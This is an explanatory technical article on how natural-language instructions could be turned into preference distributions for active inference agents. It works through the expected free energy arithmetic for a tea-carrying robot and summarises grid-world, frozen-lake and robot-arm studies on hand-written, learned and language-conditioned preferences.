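# Turning natural-language goals into preference distributions for active inference agents

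## How an active inference agent is given a goal

Active inference is a theory of perception and action, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and collaborators, that is now also used to build artificial agents. An active inference agent acts to bring about the observations it expects to receive. Its goal is a probability distribution over observations, rather than a reward function, the rule that scores outcomes for a reinforcement learning agent. For example, a thermostat built this way would give high probability to thermometer readings near 20 degrees, then choose the heating actions most likely to produce them. Reward in reinforcement learning usually comes from the environment, but *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022) points out that an active inference agent has its own preferences, which it pursues in whatever environment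 it enters.

Designers usually write this preference distribution by hand, as a short vector of numbers. But people express their wishes in sentences such as "bring me my tea", and a few researchers have proposed that a translator, which could be a language model or some other trained component, should turn such a sentence into the distribution. A planning algorithm will use the translator's numbers unchanged, so it matters what the algorithm does with them.

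### The generative model

An active inference agent receives *observations* from its sensors and infers the *hidden states* of the world that produced them. It chooses among *policies*, which in this field are sequences of actions. (In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state.) Its *generative model* is a probabilistic account of how hidden states change and how they produce observations.

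Suppose a household robot is standing in a kitchen with a full cup of tea on a tray when somebody calls out, "Bring me my tea, and don't spill it." The hallway may be clear or cluttered, and the tray blocks the robot's view of the floor. A model of this situation has four parts, which the literature labels with letters.

- A, the likelihood, gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state. In the kitchen the robot always observes "no tea delivered". At the end of a clear hallway it observes "delivered" with probability 0.9 and "spilled" with probability 0.1. For a cluttered hallway the two numbers swap.
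- B, the transitions, gives the probability of each next hidden state under each action. "Carry" takes the robot down the hallway, "wait" keeps it in the kitchen, and neither changes the clutter.
- C, the preferences, is the distribution over observations that encodes the goal.
- D, the initial beliefs, gives the probabilities of the hidden states at the start. The robot is certainly in the kitchen, and the hallway is as likely to be clear as cluttered.

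Larger models repeat these parts. In pymdp, an open-source Python library for active inference, a designer supplies one A and one C for each observation channel (a stream of one kind of reading, such as location or reward), and one B and one D for each factor of the hidden state. Some authors add a fifth part, E, for habits. Van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2025) mention E in *A concise mathematical description of active inference in discrete time* but leave it out for simplicity.

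C differs from A, B and D because it describes how things ought to turn out rather than how they are. The notation often hides this. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) object that the literature writes P(o) both for the probability that the agent's model gives an observation and for the agent's preference for it. The two are rarely equal. A language model translating a goal could also confuse them. If asked for "the probability of a spill", it might estimate how often robots spill tea, which belongs in A and is not part of the goal.

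### Expected free energy

The agent scores each policy by its *expected free energy*, G, and favors low scores. One common form is

G(π) = − information gain − pragmatic value

with

information gain = E[ KL( q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π) ) ]

pragmatic value = E[ ln C(o) ]

Here π is a policy, s is a hidden state, o is an observation, and q is the agent's beliefs and predictions under that policy. E is the average over the observations the agent predicts. C(o) is the probability that the preference distribution gives to o, and its natural logarithm is the *log-preference*, measured in nats. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. Pragmatic value is high when a policy leads to preferred observations, and information gain is high when the predicted observations would change the agent's beliefs about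 the hidden state a lot.

*State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) works through a small example of how much information is worth on this scale. An agent at position 0 on a line has a sensor whose noise variance is 1 + x² at position x. If the agent stays put, its next reading yields about 0.55 nats of information gain. If it moves to position 2, where the sensor is noisier, the reading yields about 0.17 nats. With constant noise, both actions would yield the same information gain, so the agent would choose between them based on its preferences alone.

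The other common form is

G(π) = risk + observation ambiguity

with

risk = KL( q(o | π) ‖ C(o) )

observation ambiguity = E[ H( p(o | s) ) ]

Risk is the divergence between the observations a policy is expected to produce and the preferred ones. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the average here is over the hidden states the agent predicts. Most papers call the second term "ambiguity", which refers to noisy sensors, not unclear language.

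For preferences over observations, the two forms give the same number. Information gain equals the entropy of the predicted observations minus the observation ambiguity. In other words, the information an agent expects a reading to provide about the hidden state is its total uncertainty about the reading minus the part due to sensor noise. Substituting this into the first form combines the entropy of the predicted observations with the pragmatic value to give the risk. Van Oostrum and colleagues prove the equality in an appendix, and Champion and colleagues also derive it. The proof relies on Bayes' rule, so the agent's beliefs and predictions must come from one consistent model. It fails when a designer replaces preferences over observations with preferences over hidden states, a case discussed below.

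In *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, Kenny (2026) notes that the free energy principle, the general theory behind active inference, does not specify one precise definition of expected free energy. The paper also describes a way to choose actions without using expected free energy, so the same preference distribution could lead to different behavior under a different planner.

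### From a vector to a distribution

Designers usually type a vector of ordinary numbers, positive or negative, rather than probabilities. The software converts these numbers to probabilities with the *softmax* function, which raises e to the power of each number and divides by the total. For example, if a designer assigns 2 to "delivered", 0 to "no tea" and −2 to "spilled", the powers are about 7.39, 1 and 0.14. Dividing each by their total, about 8.52, gives probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

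| Vector | Delivered | No tea | Spilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, −2 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 12, 10, 8 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1, 0, −1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 4, 0, −4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |

Adding 10 to every entry in the vector of log-preferences doesn't change the agent's goal, because only the differences between entries matter. *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) states the general rule that log-preferences have meaning only up to an additive constant. A gap of 2 nats makes one observation about 7.4 times as probable as another under the preference distribution. Multiplying the vector by a number greater than 1 widens every gap, so the agent pursues its preferred observations more strongly. Shrinking the vector toward zero brings the distribution closer to uniform and the agent closer to indifference.

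The ratio between two outcomes' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference between their values in nats. Sajid and colleagues tested an agent on a small frozen lake, a three-by-three grid with a goal and a hole, and gave the rewarding outcome 4 nats and the unrewarding one −4, which makes the first about 3,000 times as probable as the second. VERSES's *Building a POMDP model from scratch*, a guide to the company's modelling software, suggests 6 for rain and −8 for no rain when an agent likes rain and is very averse to its absence. That 14-nat difference gives odds of about 1.2 million to one, and someone who says "very averse" is unlikely to mean odds that high.

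A translator also needs to know whether the software expects unnormalized probabilities or log-preferences, because a planner will accept either without raising an error. Van Oostrum and colleagues work through the T-maze, a standard test in which one arm of a maze holds a reward and the other a loss, and a cue elsewhere shows which is which. They give 3 to reward, 2 to no reward and 1 to loss, and call the result an unnormalized preference distribution. Taken literally, that means probabilities of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. If the numbers are log-preferences, softmax turns them into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The printed results show that they are log-preferences, because once the cue has pointed right, the agent goes right with probability 0.52, whereas unnormalized probabilities would have given 0.37.

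### Two policies scored by hand

For the robot with the tray, the vector 2, 0, −2 gives log-preferences of −0.143 for "delivered", −2.143 for "no tea" and −4.143 for "spilled".

If the robot waits, it will certainly observe "no tea", which has a pragmatic value of −2.143. The robot learns nothing about the hallway from this observation, so information gain is zero and G is 2.143.

If the agent carries the tea, it expects a delivery or a spill with equal probability, because it does not know whether the hallway is clear. The pragmatic value is the average of −0.143 and −4.143, which is again −2.143. But either outcome would move its belief about the hallway from 50/50 to 90/10, an information gain of 0.368 nats, so G is 2.143 − 0.368 = 1.775. The other form of G gives the same result, with a risk of 1.450 plus an observation ambiguity of 0.325.

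Carrying the tea has the lower G. In the usual scheme, the agent samples a policy with probabilities given by a softmax of −G, so this robot would set off about 59% of the time, with an even chance of spilling the tea each time. The only advantage of going is that the outcome, even a spill, would be informative about the hallway. The speaker presumably did not want the robot to risk a spill for that information.

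If "spilled" is given −3 instead of −2, the pragmatic value of carrying relative to waiting drops by half a nat. This is more than the information is worth, so waiting scores higher by 0.132. Halving the new vector to 1, 0, −1.5 makes carrying score higher again, by 0.118, while doubling it to 4, 0, −6 makes waiting score higher by 0.632. All four vectors rank the three outcomes in the same order.

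The scale of the vector thus sets how much weight the agent gives to achieving the goal relative to gaining information. Sajid and colleagues present active inference as having the advantage of not needing a separate parameter to weigh reward against curiosity, though they concede that the precision of the agent's priors plays an analogous role. In the tea example it does so quite directly, because whoever chooses the numbers in the vector also sets that balance. The agents that Sajid and colleagues describe do have a temperature parameter, but it divides the whole of G, so it changes how random the choice among policies is without changing their ranking.

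### What the designer decides

Before setting magnitudes, a designer makes several decisions, including which channels should carry preferences. pymdp's *T-Maze Demo* shows ordinary practice. Its agent has channels for location, outcome and cue. The designer assigns zero to every location and cue, and 0, 2 and −3 to no outcome, reward and punishment. A row of zeros is a uniform distribution, so the agent is indifferent to its location except as a means to the reward. A channel the designer never considered also gets zeros, so the planner treats an undecided preference as indifference. With flat preferences everywhere, the frozen-lake agent of Sajid and colleagues fell into the hole as often as it reached the goal. It averaged about 50 points out of 100, compared with 99.9 when its preferences were in place.

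When an agent has preferences over several observation channels, planners commonly add them up. The formula in *Active Inference for Self-Organizing Multi-LLM Systems* (2024) sums the log-preferences over all channels and time steps, weighting each by the predicted probability of its observation. As a result, a gap of 2 nats in one channel outweighs a gap of 1 nat in another, even if no one meant to compare them. Adding preferences this way also rules out a preference in one channel that depends on the reading in another. For example, "Keep quiet if the baby is asleep" needs a single channel whose readings record both the noise level and whether the baby is asleep.

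Preferences can be defined over hidden states as well as observations. For example, an agent could prefer that the floor be dry (a state) or that its camera show a dry floor (an observation), and a smudged lens may produce the second when the floor is wet. According to *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, preferences over observations are convenient because they require only a snapshot of the world in the right condition, but artificial agents have rarely used them because rich observations such as camera images are hard to match.

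A designer cannot always convert a preference over observations into an equivalent preference over states. Champion and colleagues consider a sensor with two readings that indicates the true state with probability 0.6, and a designer who wants the first reading with probability 0.8. Solving for the state preferences that would produce this gives 2 and −1, which are not probabilities. No valid solution exists because even in the best state, the first reading appears only 60% of the time. An agent can still plan with the 0.8 preference over readings, but its risk will never reach zero.

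When preferences are over states, risk plus observation ambiguity is only an upper bound on the expected free energy G, assuming that preferences over states and over observations share one likelihood. The policy that minimizes this bound may not minimize G. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) justifies substituting one kind of risk, over states or over observations, for the other by assuming that the divergence between the predicted and the true posterior beliefs is small. Whether this holds depends on the whole model, so a translator given only the instruction cannot check it.

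Finally, preferences can change over time. Many designers use the same vector C for every time step, but *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026), which models how people read charts, gives C a time index. Even a constant vector affects timing. Suppose "delivered" has a value of 2 and "no tea" has a value of 0. If the robot's sensor goes on reading "delivered" after the delivery, each step of delay loses the robot 2 nats, so it prefers to deliver sooner even though nobody asked it to. For a ten-minute deadline, the two observations would need equal values until the ten minutes are up and different values afterwards.

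Van Oostrum and colleagues begin with a preference distribution over whole sequences of future observations and then split it into one distribution per time step, an approximation they describe as common in practice. This causes a problem for goals such as "Bring me one cup", which apply to the sequence as a whole. Unless some observation channel records how many cups have been brought, separate preferences for each step cannot distinguish a first cup from a second.

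### From an instruction to a preference distribution

A person or a program has to settle all of these matters before a spoken instruction can guide such an agent. This takes five steps.

1. Interpret the instruction. An ambiguous instruction has two or more distinct readings, each with its own preference distribution: "my tea" could be the cup on the tray or the fresh pot on the stove. An underspecified instruction leaves out conditions the speaker cares about, for instance that the tea should arrive hot.

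2. Map its words to observation channels. "Spill" can enter the goal only if some sensor reports spills. If the robot has nothing but a microphone and a map, no choice of numbers will express the second half of the sentence, and someone has to add a channel, together with the part of A that explains its readings.

3. Choose an ordering. A delivery is plainly best. Whether a spill is worse than no tea at all is a guess, if a safe one, because "don't spill it" does not compare the two. Where half a cup belongs is less obvious.

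4. Choose the magnitudes. Nothing in the sentence separates −2 from −3 for a spill, and in the example above that one nat decided whether the robot left the kitchen.

5. Choose a time by which the goal must hold. "Bring me my tea" contains no deadline, but the planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead and needs preferences for each of them. A translator that repeats one vector at every step has, in effect, told the robot to hurry.

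## Preferences written by hand: four agents in a grid world

Designers who set preferences by hand rarely check how a different distribution would have changed the agent's behavior. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) ran this check in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* by training agents on one task with four preference distributions. They varied how strongly the agent preferred its goal and whether it also had intermediate goals, neither of which is specified by an instruction such as "Go to the far corner".

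### The grid and the four distributions

The task takes place on a three-by-three grid without obstacles. Agents start in the top left tile and have to reach the bottom right one by moving up, down, left or right. Each move has a fixed result, which the agents have to learn. An episode has five time steps, so the agents make four moves and have 256 possible policies. The goal is four moves away, so only the six policies with two moves down and two to the right, in any order, reach it.

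The preference distribution gives each tile a probability, so it is defined over hidden states (where the agent is) rather than observations (what its sensors report). The difference has no effect on this grid because the agents always observe their exact location. Torresan and colleagues leave a comparison of the two kinds of preference to future work.

The researchers wrote all four distributions by hand. A "hard" goal puts nearly all the probability on one tile, and a "soft" goal spreads it over several tiles according to how many moves each is from the goal.

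| | Final goal only | Intermediate goals |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Nearly all probability on the final tile, at every step | Nearly all probability on one tile per step, tracing a route to the final tile |
| Soft | Probability spread by distance from the final tile, at every step | Probability spread by distance from a different tile at each step |

Ten agents of each kind trained for 200 episodes. The agents with hard intermediate goals did best, and all ten reached the final tile in every episode from the eighth on. Those with soft intermediate goals took longer to learn, and some still failed in several episodes after episode 17, when the main learning phase was over.

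Agents that had only a final goal improved at first, but their success rate dropped sharply around episode 50. It recovered quickly, and in most of the remaining episodes at least 60% of the agents succeeded. Over the whole experiment, agents with soft goals spent 15% of their time on the final tile, and those with hard goals spent 14.2%. A successful agent reaches that tile only at the last of five steps, so the maximum is 20%, and the two results correspond to success in about 75% and 71% of episodes. This difference is small for groups of ten agents, and the drop around episode 50 was milder with hard goals.

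The most successful agents learned less about the grid. Agents with intermediate goals settled on one of the six routes, so they seldom found out what other moves would do. Those with only a final goal made more mistakes but eventually discovered all six routes. Torresan and colleagues compare the learned transition probabilities with the true ones in plots, without summary numbers. They suggest that an agent with wider knowledge might cope better if something blocked one of the routes, but they did not test this.

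Intermediate goals helped a great deal here, but the researchers could write them only because they already knew a route. Someone who says "Go to the far corner" has not chosen among the six routes. A translator that adds hard intermediate goals has to choose one, and it needs a map to do so. If the map is out of date, the agent may prefer to stand on a tile it cannot reach.

### Why the agents preferred policies they hardly knew

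The agents with only a final goal had the preferences their designers intended, yet they sometimes gave failing policies a higher probability than successful ones. Torresan and colleagues trace this to the risk term of expected free energy, which measures how far predictions diverge from preferences. When an agent has rarely tried a policy, its predictions about where the policy leads are spread over many tiles. Such a prediction diverges only moderately from a strong preference for one tile, while a confident prediction of a different tile diverges from it much more.

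For example, suppose the preference distribution gives the final tile a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight tiles 0.01. The risk for a step is 4.61 nats if the agent is certain to be on a particular one of those eight, 0.08 if it is certain to be on the final tile, and 1.91 if it considers all nine tiles equally likely. A policy that the agent knows will reach the final tile on the fourth step has a total risk of 13.9 nats, because the agent spends the first three steps on other tiles. A policy that leaves the agent completely uncertain of its position at all four steps has a lower total risk, 7.6 nats.

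Hard intermediate goals remove the problem. The known route then matches the preferred tile at every step, and its total risk falls to 0.3.

Two other parts of the design kept the remaining agents from failing more often. First, the agents added each policy's variational free energy to its expected free energy. Variational free energy is high for policies with very uncertain results, so it made unfamiliar policies less probable, though not always by enough. Second, the agents added up the probabilities of all the policies that began with each move, and made the move with the highest total. All six successful policies begin with a move down or to the right, so together they usually determined the move even when a failing policy was the most probable. An agent with the same preferences that followed its most probable policy would have done worse.

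Torresan and colleagues also see a benefit in the effect, because an agent that tries an unfamiliar policy learns where it leads. They recommend soft goals to limit the effect, but the advantage they measured was small, and a soft goal does not help in the example above. If the log-preference for a tile falls by 1 nat for each move between it and the final tile, the known route still has the higher total risk, at 9.3 compared with 2.5 for the unknown policy.

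They conclude that writing a preference distribution is effectively the same as designing a reward function. Hard goals resemble sparse rewards, which an agent receives only on success. Soft goals resemble dense rewards, and intermediate goals resemble reward shaping, which adds rewards for progress.

### How far a wrong vector can mislead

In this experiment, the preferences were right but the agents' knowledge of the world was incomplete. A translator can cause the opposite problem by putting the wrong numbers in the preference distribution of an agent that understands its world. We can derive a limit on the damage from the definition of expected free energy alone.

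Let C be the preference distribution the speaker would endorse and C′ the one the translator writes. Suppose each log-preference in C′ differs from its value in C by at most e nats, where e is the error bound, not the base of the natural logarithm. Let G be a policy's score under C and G′ its score under C′, and suppose the agent plans T steps ahead.

1. Information gain depends on the agent's beliefs and predictions, not on its preferences, so the error changes only the pragmatic value.
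2. Pragmatic value is an average of log-preferences, and if every number in an average is off by at most e, so is the average. Over T steps, a policy's score is therefore off by at most Te.
3. Let π* be the policy with the lowest G, and π′ the policy with the lowest G′, which is the one the agent chooses. Then

G(π′) ≤ G′(π′) + Te ≤ G′(π*) + Te ≤ G(π*) + 2Te

The middle inequality holds because no policy has a lower G′ than π′. So the chosen policy is at most 2Te nats worse than the best one.

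With e = 0.5 and T = 10, each score is off by at most 5 nats, so the chosen policy is at most 10 nats worse than the best. How much that matters depends on the preference vector. In the tea example, "delivered" was 2 nats above "no tea", so observing "delivered" at all ten steps is worth 20 nats more than never observing it. The largest possible loss is half of that difference.

A loss close to the limit requires errors in opposite directions. Suppose two outcomes have log-preferences 0.9 nats apart, and the translator reverses their order by setting the better one half a nat too low and the worse one half a nat too high. If the agent can get either outcome at every step, and both are equally informative, it will choose the worse one ten times and lose 9 nats. Because only the differences between log-preferences matter, e can be as small as half the difference between the largest and smallest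 errors in the vector.

By the same reasoning, a planner can check its choice without knowing the correct preferences. If the best policy leads the runner-up by more than 2Te, no error of size e can have changed which policy ranks first. In the tea example, carrying the tea led waiting by 0.368 nats over a single step, so the choice was safe only against errors below 0.184 nats per entry. That is much more precision than anyone could get from the words "don't spill it".

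The bound rests on several assumptions.

- The agent has one observation channel. With several channels, the errors add up, so two channels that are each off by half a nat allow twice the loss.
- The generative model is correct. If it is not, the agent can choose badly even when e is zero, as the grid agents did around episode 50.
- The agent takes the policy with the lowest score. If it samples policies with a softmax instead, the error can multiply the odds between two policies by as much as the exponential of 2Te, which is about 22,000 for e = 0.5 and T = 10.

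The derivation also works for preferences over states, as in the grid, with tiles in place of observations. If the preferences change from step to step, the sum of the errors over all steps replaces Te.

### Probabilities near zero

The bound is useful only while e is small. But e measures differences between logarithms, which grow without limit as a probability approaches zero. Suppose the right probability for an outcome is 0.01 and the translator writes 0.000001. The probabilities differ by less than 0.01, but their logarithms differ by 9.2 nats. Over ten steps, the bound allows a loss of 184 nats, so it rules out almost nothing.

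If the translator gives an outcome a preferred probability of zero, its log-preference is minus infinity, and any policy with any chance of producing that outcome gets an infinitely bad score. A robot with a zero for "spilled" would never carry tea down a hallway, even a clear one, because there is always some chance of a spill. If every available policy could cause a spill, they would all have the same infinite score, and the robot would have no basis for choosing among them.

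Rounding can produce a zero by accident. The log-preferences 4, 0, −4 in the tea example give "spilled" a probability of 0.0003, which rounds to 0.00 at two decimal places. A translator that writes log-preferences instead of probabilities avoids this. The opposite mistake is to write a small probability, such as 0.001, when the speaker really means "never" and the log-preference should be minus infinity.

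A common-sense fix is to mix a small uniform distribution into the translator's distribution. If 1% of the probability is spread evenly over three outcomes, none of them can fall below 0.0033, and no two log-preferences can be more than 5.7 nats apart. This keeps every score finite but limits how strongly anyone can forbid an outcome, so choosing the size of the uniform part is part of specifying the goal.

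Hard goals are vulnerable to this problem because they give almost every outcome a probability near zero. In the nine-tile example with probabilities of 0.92 and 0.01, a translator that names the wrong tile for a single step gets two entries wrong by 4.5 nats each, which adds 9 nats to the possible loss. With a soft goal, naming a neighboring tile would add much less.

The bound describes the worst case. In practice, the effect of an error depends on how likely the outcome is. If a policy has one chance in a thousand of producing an outcome, an error of 9.2 nats in that outcome's entry changes the score of the step by only 0.009 nats. Errors matter most in the entries for outcomes that the agent can easily bring about or avoid.

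Sajid and colleagues' frozen lake experiment shows what can happen when one such entry is missing. The lake has a hole in one of two positions and a Frisbee, which is the goal, in the other. When the researchers penalized the hole but gave the agents no preference for the Frisbee, the average score was zero. The agents did not know which position held the hole, so they avoided both and moved around until they reached the limit of 15 moves. With a preference for the Frisbee and no penalty for the hole, they scored 99.5 out of 100 and needed about three moves. A person who says "Don't fall in the hole" assumes the listener has come to fetch the Frisbee, but a translator working from that sentence alone would penalize the hole and leave out the preference for the Frisbee.

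### Preferences learned from exposure

Several researchers have looked for ways to avoid setting the numbers by hand, at first without using language. In the simplest approach, described by Mazzaglia and colleagues, an active inference agent treats the reward from a reinforcement learning environment as its log-preference. This saves work only if somebody has already written a suitable reward.

Sajid and colleagues instead let an agent form preferences from its own experience on the frozen lake. Their agent keeps a count for each outcome, starting at 1, and increases the count whenever the outcome occurs. Formally, the counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over probability distributions. The agent prefers outcomes with higher counts and acts to bring them about, which raises their counts further.

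The preferences such an agent learns depend on what happens to it early on. In some runs, the agent fell into the hole first and could not leave, so it kept observing the hole until the episode ended and learned to prefer it. In others, it kept finding the Frisbee and learned to prefer that. When the agent also had to learn how outcomes depend on location, it explored the lake at first, then went straight to the hole after five episodes.

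These preferences start out mild. If five episodes end in the hole and each adds 1 to the count for the last step, the hole has a count of 6 and the two other outcomes have 1 each. That gives the hole a probability of 0.75 and puts it 1.8 nats above each of the others. To reach the 8-nat gap that the same researchers set by hand for their main experiment, the agent would have to fall in almost 3,000 times.

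Sajid and colleagues count the hole-seeking agent as a success, because it learns a consistent way of behaving and keeps to it. They acknowledge that this is undesirable for anyone who wants the agent to solve a problem chosen in advance. Someone who gives the agent an instruction wants it to solve such a problem.

*Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas et al., 2021) extended the method to agents that use neural networks and see images. The researchers first trained each agent's model of its environment and then froze it, so that any later change in behavior came from the preferences alone. When the lake stayed the same, the agents developed precise preferences and kept to a small part of it. When the researchers changed the layout periodically, the preferences remained uncertain and the agents kept exploring. The agents received no reward,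 and nobody specified their preferences. To give them a particular goal, a person would have to arrange their experiences so that they met the desired outcome most often.

### Preferences learned from experts

Learning from demonstrations makes the agent's preferences depend on a person's wishes again. In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) train a model on pairs of successive observations from an expert's behavior. The model learns which observation the expert would move to next from the current one, and the agent uses this as its preference, so the preference changes with the agent's situation.

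Their example of why this helps is the mountain car, a standard control problem. A car in a valley has an engine too weak to drive straight up to the goal, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. With a single fixed preference for positions near the goal, backing up looks like a mistake. An expert's demonstration includes the detour and supplies the kind of intermediate goals that Torresan and colleagues wrote by hand.

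Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *R-AIF*, applied this idea to simulated robots that work from camera images. They argue that a single goal state gives the agent too little guidance, and that writing a preference distribution by hand is impractical for realistic tasks. Their system starts with a few demonstrations and trains a neural network to produce a preferred state for each time step. After each episode, training moves the preferred states toward those the agent passed through if it succeeded, and away from them if it failed, with the most weight on the states near the end. The system can also turn a preferred state back into an image, which makes it much easier for a person to see what the robot is aiming for than inspecting a vector of log-preferences would.

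The most recent version, described in *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy under Limited Demonstration Data through Preference Regret* (Nguyen, Song and colleagues, 2026), learns from only five demonstration episodes per task. Demonstrations may reach the same goal by different routes, and fitting them all with one distribution may lose some of those routes. The researchers therefore use a mixture of several preference distributions. On the three-by-three grid, such a mixture could in principle keep all six routes open, whereas a single series of hard intermediate goals keeps only one.

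They tested the system on 32 simulated tasks, training it for a million steps on each. It succeeded at least 97% of the time on 23 of them, including moving a kettle, but less than half the time on four, and 8% of the time when inserting a peg from the side. On a physical robot arm that had to reach a target, it succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 29% for the best of the three alternatives.

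These robots learn from a reward the environment gives them when they succeed, as well as from their learned preferences. The agent's training signal subtracts the "preference regret", which is the reward predicted for the preferred trajectory minus the reward predicted for the agent's own. If the demonstrations were poor and the agent finds something better, the regret is negative, so subtracting it raises the training signal. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this lets the agent overcome bad preferences. An agent that plans from a translated preference distribution has no such second signal, so it will pursue a mistranslated goal just as it would a correct one.

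The 2026 system can also take a written instruction as part of its goal, and the four kitchen tasks included one. The preferred trajectories still came from the demonstrations and the robot's own successful attempts.

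## Robots that take a sentence as the outcome to bring about

An agent can also take the instruction itself as the observation it prefers. If a robot has learned to describe its own movements, a person can give it the sentence "put red on green", and it can search for a movement that it would describe that way. Nobody then has to choose preference values for each new instruction. Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues built such a system for a robot arm that handles colored blocks (*Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action*, 2024).

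### Planning toward a description

Each sentence is a command to grasp a block, move it in one of four directions, or put it on a green, blue or yellow block. The researchers count "move left" and "put on green" as verbs, so eight verbs and five colors make 40 combinations. They recorded the arm performing each combination ten times with the blocks in different places. Each of the 400 recordings has about 50 time steps of camera images and joint angles, plus the matching sentence.

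The neural network has separate parts for images, joint angles and words. The language part generates a sentence from a list of ten numbers, called a parametric bias, which works as a code for that sentence. Another part coordinates the images and joint angles, and at every time step it produces its own version of the code. If b is the sentence's code and b_t is the movement's version at step t, training penalizes the difference between them:

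binding loss = k · Σ (b_t − b)²

The sum runs over the time steps, and k is 100. Training also penalizes errors in the predicted images, joint angles and words. After training, a movement and its description should have nearly the same code.

To plan, the robot keeps the trained network fixed and adjusts the sentence code and the hidden variables behind the movement until they make this quantity small:

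goal loss = sentence error + binding loss + w · Σ KL( q(z_t) ‖ p(z_t) )

The sentence error is the squared difference, word by word, between the goal sentence and the predicted one. On its own, it would not constrain the movement, because the robot could bring it to zero by changing b. The binding loss links the movement to the goal. In the last term, z_t stands for the hidden variables at step t, p is the network's learned prior over them, and q is the distribution the plan uses. This term, with a weight w of 0.05, keeps the plan close to movements the network has learned.

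Vijayaraghavan and colleagues call the goal loss an expected free energy, but it has no term for information gain. The KL divergence here is a penalty, so a plan scores no better for having the robot gather information before it acts.

The sentence error implies a preference distribution, though the system doesn't define one explicitly. A squared error is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/2, apart from a constant. The network represents each word as a list with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, so a wrong word puts two entries off by 1 and adds 2 nats to the error. "Put red on blue" and "put blue on green" are therefore equally poor substitutes for "put red on green", even though a speaker might mind one mistake far more than the other.

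The robot uses the same goal sentence at every time step. In the tea example, repeating one preference vector made the robot hurry. That does not happen here, because the sentence describes the whole movement and the network predicts it from the first step.

### Combinations the arm had never seen

The researchers left some combinations out of training and then asked for plans to perform them. They measured how far each plan's predicted images and joint angles were from a recording of the correct movement.

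| Possible combinations | Used in training | Error on trained combinations, new block positions | Error on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32 | 0.0306 | 0.0361 |
| 40 | 16 | 0.0342 | 0.0710 |
| 9 | 7 | 0.0341 | 0.0655 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.0405 | 0.1226 |

Networks trained on 32 of the 40 combinations handled unseen ones almost as well as familiar ones. In networks trained on many combinations, the sentence codes for the eight verbs formed a similar pattern for every color, which may have let the networks place an unseen combination by analogy. The patterns differed from color to color in networks trained on few combinations.

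These errors do not measure how often a plan would have worked. When the network failed, it usually planned a competent movement with the wrong block, or a different action with the right one. The researchers acknowledge that such plans differ only modestly from the correct recording, which probably kept the average error low. They also tested the plans only in simulation inside the network, never on the arm. They warn that a one-pixel error in the small camera images could put the hand off by several centimeters, and the blocks are only 5 centimeters wide. Each plan took several minutes to compute.

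They do report success rates for the reverse task, in which the network watches a movement and names it. The network trained on 32 combinations correctly named 71% of the unseen ones, and 72.5% of the familiar ones when the blocks were in new positions. The researchers suggest that noisy camera images lowered these rates. Naming accuracy matters for planning because the robot's goal is a description. If the network wrongly describes moving the blue block as "move red left", the robot can satisfy its preference while moving the wrong block.

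Copying the sentence into the goal removes the translation error from the preference distribution, but the same mistake can reappear in the generative model, which now has to represent what the words mean. The previous section's bound on losses assumes a correct generative model, so it does not apply when that model contains the mistake.

### Commands backed by a reward

The same laboratory later trained robots to follow commands without showing them any correct movements. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), Tinker, Doya and Tani used a simulated vehicle with an arm, a camera and touch sensors. There are 180 commands, each combining one of six verbs, one of six colors and one of five shapes, as in "push left red pillar". The final version appeared in *Science Advances* in July 2026.

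The robot hears the command at every step of an episode, so the command is an observation. It is not the preferred observation, however. The objective is

G = − curiosity − reward − motor entropy

Curiosity is the information gain from each new observation, and motor entropy favors varied movements. Tinker and colleagues replaced the log-preference with a reward they designed, a substitution that Mazzaglia and colleagues described.

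Here the simulator rewards the robot for doing what the command says, as defined by a hand-written rule for each verb. "Watch" means facing the object from 6 to 10 meters away for six steps in a row. "Be near" means facing it from less than 6 meters, without touching it, for five steps. "Push left" means moving the object more than 0.2 meters to the robot's left while the wheels turn slowly, so that the robot has to use its arm. Each rule translates a verb into a goal by fixing one reading of it and adding numbers that a person who says "be near the pole" has not specified.

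The robot also hears a second voice, which names any goal it achieves, including goals nobody asked for. This voice helps the robot learn how words go with actions, and is a source of curiosity. A designer could instead have made the robot prefer to hear the voice repeat the command, which would have been close to the arm's design.

Ten robots trained on 60 of the 180 sentences for 60,000 episodes each. They succeeded on 85.1% of the commands they had not trained on, compared with 41% for robots without the curiosity term. With twice as much training, the robots without curiosity reached 80.8%, so curiosity mainly made learning faster. A standard reinforcement learning system almost never succeeded when it had to learn all six verbs, and reached about 59% when it had to learn only three.

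Success on new commands fell to 29% when the researchers reduced the vocabulary to 48 possible sentences. They attribute the drop to the smaller variety of combinations. But they always trained on a third of the sentences, so the robots with the small vocabulary learned only 16 commands instead of 60. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of a richer vocabulary from that of more examples. Tinker and colleagues also contrast their result with a rise from 57% to 71% in the earlier arm study, but this comparison is weak because the arm network's 71% was for naming movements, not for carrying out commands.

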